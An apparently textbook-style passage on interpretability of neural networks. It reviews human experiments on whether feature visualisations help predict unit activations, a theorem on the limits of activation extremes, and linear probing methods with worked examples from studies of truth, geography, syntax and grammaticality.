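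People chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesised pictures, 92% with photographs and close to 50% without reference images. The synthesised pictures therefore helped, but less than the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. With photographs, people also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often very confident in them. Photographs still helped more when the researchers used units known for their clear synthesised pictures. Experts on image networks did no better than other people. With only one reference image, which activated the unit strongly, accuracy was 65% for a synthesised picture and 73% for a photograph.

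The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, but their results agreed. Some of the photographs' advantage may arise because matching one photograph to another is easier than matching a photograph to a strange synthetic image. That advantage is fair, since the aim is to predict responses to photographs. A more serious limitation is that the test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. Borowski and colleagues chose them to give people the best possible chance, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

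### Predicting the effect of a change

Asking people to choose between two photographs does not properly test the main argument for synthesising images, which is that it can separate features that occur together in photographs. Someone who mistakes a bird detector for a branch detector will still pick the photograph of a bird on a branch.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test whether the pictures help people predict how a unit responds to photographs. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. For example, if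 the unit responds to a bird in the photograph, someone who knows this should choose the copy in which the bird is visible.

Fifty online participants did the task in each of five conditions. Average accuracy was 68% with synthesised pictures and 60% with no references. It was 66% to 67% with photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesised pictures, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The differences between the four kinds of reference were within the margin of error, so the results did not show the supposed advantage of synthesised pictures or any benefit from mixing them with photographs.

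People could reach 60% without references because some parts of a photograph are obviously more likely to matter. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%, and so did always choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer region. The two researchers who had designed the experiment did only 1 to 6 percentage points better, so lack of effort does not explain the low scores. However, the squares were all the same size and may have been too crude to separate a beak from the rest of a head. A finer intervention might have revealed a difference.

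### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same choice between two photographs to compare nine networks. The oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), had 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about randomly chosen units. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthesised pictures were less helpful than photographs for every network. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its synthesised pictures more useful, but photographs were still far better.

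For two of the networks, the researchers made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, while keeping the same reference images. Accuracy with synthesised pictures fell almost to 50%, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. The harder task still seems fair, because the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top to suggest that the unit responds to something different there. People had apparently learned to recognise the unit's most extreme inputs without learning much about the rest. For ordinary use this result matters more than the 82%, because few ordinary photographs bring a unit close to its maximum activation.

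### A shortcut in the test

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) first measured a flaw in the comparison of networks. Participants also see reference images that activate the unit weakly. If these weak references show corn, and one of the two test photographs also shows corn, a participant can pick the other without knowing what the unit detects.

To find out how much this shortcut helps, Colin and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each activated a unit, then replaced the top-ranked references with photographs from around rank 25,000. These contain little or no information about what the unit detects, so people who relied on understanding it should have scored 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for units of ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for units of the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 1,840 trials). Neither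 result is plausibly due to luck, and the shortcut clearly helped more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32.

This distorts the earlier ranking. In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, which made ResNet-50 look easier to interpret. But ResNet-50 gains 23 points over its own baseline and ViT-B/32 gains 26 or 27 over its own, so the order reverses. Another possible correction is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible, which was 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32. Both networks then score a little under 60%, which makes them about equal. The safest conclusion is that the original three-point difference is no evidence about which network is easier to interpret.

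This problem affects the comparison between photographs and synthesised pictures less, because the comparison uses the same units for both. In the 2020 trials with a single strongly activating reference, participants had no weakly activating images to use for elimination, and photographs still led by 73% to 65%.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In the first, participants see a new photograph and click where they think the feature appears. In the second, they describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used directions found by sparse autoencoders in a late layer of each model as the features, because single units are often polysemantic. To choose comparable features, they took the same 559 photographs for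 every model and selected the three features that contributed most to the model's label for each photograph.

The clicks need a score that works both for features confined to a small spot and for features spread across the image. A separate program first makes a heatmap of where the feature is active in the photograph. Let p be the share of the heatmap that is no more active than the clicked point, and m the share that is no more active than the heatmap's average. The score is

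- 0.5 × p/m if p is less than m
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

Suppose m is 0.8, which means the feature is concentrated in a small area. A click with p = 0.9 scores 0.75, and a click with p = 0.4 scores 0.25. A click on a point of average activity always scores 0.5. The researchers call this score the chance level, but random clicks would average 0.35 when m is 0.8 and 0.5 only when m is 0.5. The expected score for guessing therefore still varies between features, which is a version of the problem that the new tasks were meant to remove.

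Descriptions are scored for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and nine image patches that strongly activate the feature. Descriptions matched with the wrong features average 0.19 on this score. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Neither score directly tests whether a description is true of the model, and two people can agree on a wrong description.

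Of about 440 people recruited, 377 passed the quality checks, and they gave about 13,400 responses. All six models were vision transformers. Two learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on large collections of data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. The table gives the pointing score as a percentage.

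| Model | Training | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

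ViT-B, which is the same size as the foundation models, beat all four on pointing, plausibility and agreement. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another program, ViT-B stayed first on pointing, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP are weak is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general gap between the two kinds of training.

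Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the study, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). Feeling that you understand a feature is thus weak evidence that you do, which is a problem for any study that asks people to rate how clear an explanation is.

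Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas had higher pointing scores (a correlation of 0.91). Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the pointing score and a model's accuracy at classifying images (−0.48), and they conclude that the two are largely independent. However, with only six models, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

The study cannot show whether the synthesised pictures helped, because no group did the tasks without them. For every feature, participants saw one synthesised picture, made with MACO, alongside nine photographs and nine heatmaps. The closest evidence is still the mixed condition of the 2021 experiment, in which synthesised pictures and photographs together were no better than photographs alone.

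### Does the network process the pictures like photographs?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network for a possible reason for these results. If a synthesised picture of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. They tested this on InceptionV1, using pictures made for the units of its last layer. Each of those units stands for one category, so it is clear what the unit is supposed to detect.

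For each layer, they used a rank correlation to measure how similarly two images activated the units. The correlation is high when the units that respond most to one image also respond most to the other. They then rescaled it so that 0 is the average correlation between photographs of different categories, such as a cat and an aeroplane, and 1 is the average between photographs of the same category. If those averages were 0.2 and 0.6 in some layer, a correlation of 0.4 between cat pictures and cat photographs would become 0.5.

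The result was close to zero through about the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that photographs resembled the synthesised pictures of their own category no more than they resembled photographs of other categories. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since those layers respond to edges and textures, and a drawing of a cat can have different textures from a photograph. The difference in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, because those layers include units that respond to parts of objects.

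Unfamiliarity of the kind found in photographs of new categories is not enough to explain why the synthesised pictures failed this test. The researchers checked this using photographs from a collection that contains none of the categories the network had learned. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar category still activated the network far more similarly than a synthesised picture and a photograph did.

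Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, which goes slightly further than their measurement supports. The test compares whole layers, whereas a synthesised picture by design omits whatever does not raise one unit's activation. A picture could correctly show pointed ears and still activate the network very differently from a photograph that also contains a sofa and a window. But photographs of the same category also differ in their backgrounds, and they passed the test. The result is a good reason to distrust a picture until other evidence supports it, but it does not show that what the picture depicts is wrong.

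Passing the test would not prove that a picture shows what a unit detects, either. The researchers imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit detects only the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test, but it could lead people to think the unit detects cows.

### What the extremes leave open

Even perfect pictures would show only where a unit's activation is highest, and sometimes also where it is lowest. These extremes do not determine the unit's activation in between.

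Suppose two units each take a single input x between 0 and 1. The first outputs x and the second outputs x<sup>10</sup>. Feature visualisation gives the same result for both, because both have their lowest output, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. But at x = 0.7, the first outputs 0.7 and the second about 0.03. If x measured how furry an animal looks, a moderately furry animal would strongly activate the first unit and barely affect the second. Someone who had seen only the extremes could not tell which unit was which.

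Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone knows which inputs produce a unit's lowest and highest activations, and knows both values. If they always predict the value halfway between the two, they will never be wrong by more than half the range. No other rule based on this information can guarantee a smaller error if the unit might be any function that a neural network can compute, because for every rule there is a possible unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

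The proof uses two functions. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1. The other rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any single prediction for that point must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Networks with ReLU units can compute both functions exactly. The same pair shows that knowing the extremes does not guarantee that someone can tell even whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

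Knowing the form of the unit's function can help. If the unit has one input and its output is a straight line, the two extremes determine the function completely. They may not be enough if the unit computes a weighted sum of several inputs. With inputs between 0 and 1, for example, weights of (3, 4) and (4, 3) both give a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 7 at (1, 1). Penalising the length of the input distinguishes the two sets of weights, because the best input is then proportional to the weights, as in the earlier worked example. But this works only because the form of the function is already known, which is not the case for a unit deep inside a network.

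### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not measure how useful the pictures are on average. People who scored 82% with synthesised pictures had learned something about those units. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with the theorem, since a person's guesses may happen to suit the units that training usually produces. But nobody knows how to tell in advance which units those are. The misleading functions in the proof are very simple, so networks might learn similar ones, though how often they do is an open question. People scored near chance on slightly less extreme photographs, which suggests that, in the two networks tested, what a unit responded to most strongly was also a poor guide in practice to the rest of its behaviour.

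Some early evidence indicates which units are easier to predict. Across 84 units of InceptionV1, people did better on units whose gradient changed direction less during the first steps of synthesis, as expected if simpler functions are easier to predict from their extremes. The correlation was modest (−0.36), and a second measure of simplicity had no relationship to people's performance.

The theorem applies equally to someone who looks only at the photographs that activate a unit most, so it is not a reason to prefer photographs to synthesised images. However, photographs that activate the unit less strongly can supply some of the missing information.

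Geirhos and colleagues still advise using feature visualisation for exploration, but not for confirmation, and always together with other evidence such as real examples. For example, a synthesised picture of fur is a good reason to test whether a unit responds to fur, but it isn't enough evidence to report that it does. They are more wary of outside auditors relying on the pictures, because a developer can alter a network to make its pictures misleading.

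### Do newer pictures answer the criticism?

The test of how the network processes the pictures used only the 2017 method. Pictures made with MACO or VITAL might do better, but these methods borrow statistics from real photographs, so a good result would be weaker evidence that the pictures show what the unit detects.

Görgün and colleagues also tested VITAL with human participants. In their main study, 58 people rated from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched a category's name, and how well pictures of inner units matched image patches that strongly activate those units. They then described other pictures in their own words, without seeing the category's name. VITAL did best on all three tasks. On the last task, the typical description was clearly closer to the true category for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion, another method that uses statistics from real images.

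These results show that people recognise VITAL's pictures more easily, which is an improvement on pictures that nobody can identify, but not that people can predict what the unit will do. The task with image patches is also partly circular, since VITAL uses such patches as the target when it makes the picture. Ratings of how well a picture matches can be doubted for the same reason as the confidence ratings for DINOv2.

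A second study, with 42 participants, addresses the question more directly. It followed the 2021 protocol, in which people predict the effect of covering part of an image. For inner units of ResNet50, accuracy was 95.2% with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. For units that stand for categories, it was 100%, 92.9% and 90.5%. VITAL therefore seems to help people predict a unit's response better than older synthesis methods do, though the study covered only nine inner units and four categories.

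Görgün and colleagues do not answer the original criticism that ordinary photographs work at least as well as feature visualisations, because they report no results for photographs as references or for people who saw no references. Even with the Fourier method's pictures, participants scored far above the 68% of 2021, so the questions were probably easier, and some participants may have been able to answer them without references. The study also did not test inputs that activate a unit only moderately. To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask people the same questions with VITAL's pictures, with photographs and with no references, and include test images from the middle of each unit's activation range.

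## How does a probe read information from a layer?

In probing, researchers choose a property, such as whether a photograph contains snow, and look for it in the activations of a whole layer. Feature visualisation works in the opposite direction, from a chosen unit to the property it responds to.

Probing a network layer by layer goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image network to predict the same categories as the network. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points, because a probe takes a reading without changing the network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks of layers, 51% after the thirteenth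 and 31% after the last.

Later layers do better because a weighted sum can recover the category from them more easily. They cannot contain more information about a photograph than they receive from the layers below. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could recognise the danger quickly only from the photograph.

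Probes can also reveal faults in a network. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network and added a connection that let signals bypass the first half. Training then succeeded, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half.

### The steps of an experiment

The same procedure works for language models and for properties that the network never learned to output. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used it to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones:

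1. Choose a property and define it. They limited "truth" to the factual correctness of simple, uncontroversial statements.
2. Collect inputs and label them. One of their datasets fills in the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", sometimes correctly and sometimes not.
3. Freeze the network and run every input through it.
4. Record the activations at a chosen layer and token position.
5. Fit the probe to some of the recorded activations and their labels.
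6. Test it on the rest.

In the fourth step, researchers must choose which activations to use, because a language model produces a separate list of them for every token at every layer. A sentence of 10 tokens gives 400 lists in a model with 40 layers. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at "Tokyo" cannot reflect whether "Japan" or "Poland" comes later. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the full stop at the end of the statement, where earlier tests had suggested that the model stores information about the whole sentence. Researchers can also average the activations over all tokens or let the probe learn how much weight to give each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes both this choice and the fitting method in its definition of a probe.

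Researchers usually choose a layer by training a probe on each one and comparing the results. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probes were most accurate at telling true statements from false ones in the middle layers of every model tested. The comparison should use examples separate from the test set, because choosing the layer with the best test score makes that score overestimate the probe's accuracy.

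Because the network is frozen, researchers only need to record its activations once. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images per second by running the network, but 6,000 per second using saved activations.

### Three ways to fit a linear probe

Let h be the list of activations for one input, w a list of weights of the same length, and b a constant. For a yes-or-no property, the usual choice is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

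p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Training sets w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. With more than two categories, as in Alain and Bengio's experiment, the probe computes one score per category and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1.

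For a quantity such as a date, researchers use linear regression:

ŷ = w·h + b

Here training minimises the squared difference between the prediction ŷ and the true value y, summed over the examples. Adding a penalty λ‖w‖² gives ridge regression, which helps when a layer has thousands of units and the probe could otherwise memorise its training examples. If the rows of a matrix A hold the activations and Y holds the true values, both centred on zero so that b drops out, a formula gives the best weights directly:

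W = (A<sup>T</sup>A + λI)<sup>−1</sup>A<sup>T</sup>Y

The difference-of-means probe, also known as the mass-mean probe, is simpler still. It averages the activations of the positive examples to get μ<sup>+</sup>, averages those of the negative examples to get μ<sup>−</sup>, and uses the direction from one to the other:

θ = μ<sup>+</sup> − μ<sup>−</sup>

Suppose a layer has two units, and the mean activations are (2, 1) for true statements and (0, 1) for false ones. The direction is the difference between these means, (2, 0). The midpoint between the means, (1, 1), has a score of 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 along this direction, which is the threshold. A new statement with activations (1.5, 4) scores 3, so the probe labels it true. The second unit has no effect because its mean is the same for both classes.

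### When the methods disagree

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions for the same data. For example, three true statements might lie at (0, −1), (2, 1) and (4, 3), and three false ones at (−2, −1), (0, 1) and (2, 3). The class means are again (2, 1) and (0, 1), so the difference-of-means probe has direction (2, 0) and threshold 2. It misclassifies two of the six statements: the true one at (0, −1) scores 0, and the false one at (2, 3) scores 4. Logistic regression would instead give the direction (1, −1), along which every true statement scores 1 and every false one scores −1.

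This is because a second feature, perhaps the length of the statement, moves the activations along (1, 1) whether or not the statement is true. Logistic regression finds a direction that cancels out this movement. Marks and Tegmark argue that this direction is therefore a good classifier but a poor guide to how the network represents truth. In the example, changing a statement from false to true moves its activations by (2, 0), which the difference of means recovers. For new data that resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark also give a correction that replaces θ with Σ<sup>−1</sup>θ, where Σ describes how activations vary around their class means. In the example, this would turn (2, 0) almost exactly towards (1, −1).

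So the better method depends on whether the goal is to detect the property or to find a direction for altering it. For detection, the methods often perform similarly. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, logistic regression was among the most accurate methods and the difference of means did reasonably well, while small neural networks used as probes did worse than the linear classifiers.

### Choosing what to hold out

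A probe for truth can rely on a shortcut, just as the imagined probe for wolves relied on snow. In true statements such as "The city of Beijing is in China", the city and country are closely associated, so a probe could detect that association instead of truth. Randomly splitting the statements into training and test sets would not expose this, because the shortcut works in both. Adding "not" reverses the relationship, since "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false but contains the same associated pair. Marks and Tegmark measured a similar reversal in the probabilities that a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model assigned to statements. These probabilities had a correlation with truth of 0.85 for the plain statements and −0.63 for the negated ones.

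Marks and Tegmark built separate datasets for different topics and templates, to train probes on one and test them on another. In a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", so a probe trained on the first template would tend to get the second backwards. In the 70-billion-weight model, both separated along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark take this as evidence that larger models develop a more general representation of truth. By contrast, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different question-answering tasks found directions with little in common.

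Such results are hard to reconcile because a new dataset usually changes several things at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested three of these changes separately. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite each pair in textbook, patient, clinical note and casual styles. They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on all four versions of the other 100. They also tested probes on medical specialties left out of training and on questions from other exam collections.

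The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. A change of style lowered AUROC by about 0.10 and a change of specialty by about 0.03, averaged over four language models. Moving to another collection lowered it by 0.12 in one case and 0.21 in the other, and differences in question format did not explain the larger drop. The probes had apparently learned something about how the original collection was put together as well as about medical correctness.

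Probes for properties other than truth can have the same problem. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency scored more than a third lower on essays from other sources.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people, works and events through Llama 2 and recorded the activations at each name's last token. They then used ridge regression to train probes that predict latitude and longitude or a date from those activations. The table gives results for the 70-billion-weight model. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

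| Property | Names | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location of places in the US | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Death year of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

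The nonlinear probe was a small neural network with 256 hidden units. It barely improved on the linear one, so a weighted sum could recover almost all the information that either probe could. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models. Putting ten random tokens before each name made the predictions noticeably worse, but asking the model for the location made almost no difference.

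Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might represent only which country each place is in, so an R² of 0.911 does not show that it contains a map. A probe could then learn each country's latitude and longitude from its training labels and place every city at the centre of the right country. To test this, they held out one country at a time from the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. The error was 0.071 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.164 when they did not.

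The probes did much better than chance on countries they had never seen, but clearly worse than before. They tended to place a held-out country in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, because it might instead represent which larger, cross-border region a place belongs to. For New York City, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433 when they held out a whole borough, which is close to random.

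### Recovering a parse tree

A probe can also look for relationships between words. Linguists describe the grammar of a sentence with a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are neighbours in the sentence but four links apart in the tree. "Chef" and "was" are directly linked, because the chef was out of food.

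Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between activations match these distances in the tree. Their probe is a matrix B that transforms the activations h<sub>i</sub> and h<sub>j</sub> of two words before measuring the distance between them:

d<sub>B</sub>(h<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>j</sub>)² = ‖B(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>)‖²

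Training chooses B to minimise the gap between this number and the number of links, d<sub>T</sub>, over all pairs of words in each sentence s:

min<sub>B</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> (1/|s|²) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> |d<sub>T</sub>(i, j) − d<sub>B</sub>(h<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>j</sub>)²|

Here |s| is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by its square stops long sentences from dominating.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones, and simple geometry suggests why. Suppose three words form a chain in the tree and B places them at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The squared distance between neighbours is 1, and the squared distance between the ends is 1² + 1² = 2, which is the number of links between them. The plain distance between the ends would be √2. Squared distances match the whole tree exactly if every link has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others.

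To draw a tree for a new sentence, they linked all its words so that the total predicted distance was as small as possible. They then measured what percentage of the links matched those in a collection of sentences parsed by people. The result was 82.5% for BERT-large, an early language model, and 77.0% for ELMo, an older one. Linking each word to the next gave 48.9%, and the best baseline, which passed ELMo's word vectors through a layer with random weights, gave 59.8%. B needed only 64 to 128 output dimensions, although BERT-large has 1,024 units per layer, so syntactic information seems to occupy a small part of the representation.

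This is a stricter test than training a powerful parser on the activations, which would almost certainly recover more links. Success supports the claim that one fixed transformation of the layer's activations places the words of any sentence at roughly the right distances from each other.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of these experiments look for directions. The idea that networks represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) examines how well it holds up, and distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features a network uses correspond to directions, from a weak version, in which some do. The table gives some of the survey's evidence.

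| Feature | Model | Arrangement found |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of squares in Othello | Othello-GPT | Direction |
| Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 small, Pythia | Direction |
| Liberal or conservative perspective | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B | Direction |
| Days of the week, months of the year | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B | Circle |
| Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | Spiral |
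| Position of a token in a sequence | GRU, an older type of network | Concentric layers |
| Relation between a company and its chief executive | GPT-J, OLMo 7B | No linear relation found |

The circles and spirals are evidence against the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant. Results also depend on how researchers define a feature. Linear probes on Othello-GPT were between 62% and 75% accurate when the pieces were labelled by colour, but 99% accurate when they were labelled by owner.

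Lee and colleagues propose to replace the general hypothesis with claims that can fail. Each claim must name a model, a layer, a feature f and a set of data D, and set a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented there if some W and b satisfy

E<sub>x∼D</sub>[loss(W h(x) + b, f(x))] ≤ ε

In words, the best linear probe must have a small enough average error on those data. Lee and colleagues treat the claim that the network uses the information as separate.

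Even this definition is open to dispute. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle with Monday at the top, Tuesday and Sunday are at the same height, so the vertical direction cannot distinguish them, and no other single direction puts the days in order either. But a linear probe with one score for each day can name every day perfectly, because a straight line can separate any corner of a seven-sided figure from the other six. The days of the week could therefore meet the definition if the feature is the name of the day, although the survey lists them as a counterexample.

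The mathematical arguments for linear structure mostly concern a model's last layer, where a weighted sum produces the scores for the next word. But experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why. How often two things occur together in the training text may also affect whether the relation between them is linear. Researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which often appear together in text, but not between companies and their chief executives.

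A linear probe can also succeed when the representation is more complicated than a sum of directions. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that if a network added up one direction per number, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would have the same representation. They propose that networks instead combine each item with its role, such as "first" or "subject", by multiplying every entry of the item's vector by every entry of the role's vector, and then add up the results for all the items. A weighted sum can still recover the item in a given role. Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to several networks, and the probes they calculated from it performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way.

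### A direction for grammaticality

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Researchers usually test a model's grammar by checking whether it gives "These dogs like to jump" a higher probability than "These dogs likes to jump". Critics object that probability also depends on how common the words are and how plausible the sentence is. Li and Kim therefore examined the activations of 25 language models with 14 million to 14 billion weights.

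Each difference-of-means probe was trained on the last layer's activations for 1,600 sentences, usually taken at the closing punctuation mark. Each fit was repeated 100 times with different samples. A probe counted as successful if its accuracy was at least 5 percentage points higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels and the difference was significant.

To see whether the direction was general, Li and Kim took 40 datasets, each about one grammatical contrast, and tested the probe from each dataset on all the others and on held-out sentences from its own. On average across the models, 55.9% of these combinations succeeded, ranging from 7.8% for the smallest model to 94.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out pairs that concerned the same grammatical phenomenon, such as subject-verb agreement, lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher within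 a phenomenon than between phenomena, so the direction was largely but not entirely shared. As a control, they also probed the token just before a sentence became ungrammatical and found no signal.

Li and Kim also checked in two ways whether the probes merely detected plausible sentences. First, they applied the probes to datasets that contrast other properties, including plausibility, truth and how easy a sentence is to picture. The probes succeeded in only 11.2% of these tests. Second, they trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones, in which verbs had unsuitable subjects or objects. "The lamp ate the idea" is a grammatical example. A probe for plausibility would reject all such sentences and so could not tell the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by only 1.06 points, and by no more than 4.34 points in any model. Plausibility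 somewhat influences the direction, but it cannot account for most of the result.

Sentence probability does not explain the probes' accuracy either. When Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points for any model.

However, the probes were not very accurate. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes for English were right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Kim deliberately used a simple probe and did not search for the best layer, so a better-tuned probe might be accurate enough to judge individual sentences. Their result is better evidence that many kinds of grammatical error shift the activations in a similar direction. In the Llama models, this direction carried over from English to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin with little loss, while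 in OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B it carried over much less often.

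## What does a successful probe prove?

Li and Kim's probes could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but this doesn't show whether the language models use the same direction to predict the next word. A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network works. It may have learned the property mostly from its own training labels. The property may be so easy to read from the input that even an untrained network's activations would preserve it. Or the probe may have detected something else that usually accompanies the property. Researchers can check for all three problems, but a probe that passes these checks still shows only that the information is decodable. To find out whether the network uses it, they have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

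### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe could do on a task with no linguistic content. They began with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activations for one word in a sentence and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as a verb, for example. They then defined

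selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Each word keeps the same random tag wherever it occurs, so a probe can predict the tags in new sentences, but only by memorising each word's tag. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat guessing on new sentences, and the control would not measure memorisation.

The table gives results for the first layer of the language model ELMo.

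| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags. It also learned nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, the most common way to stop such probes from memorising, did not reliably raise selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

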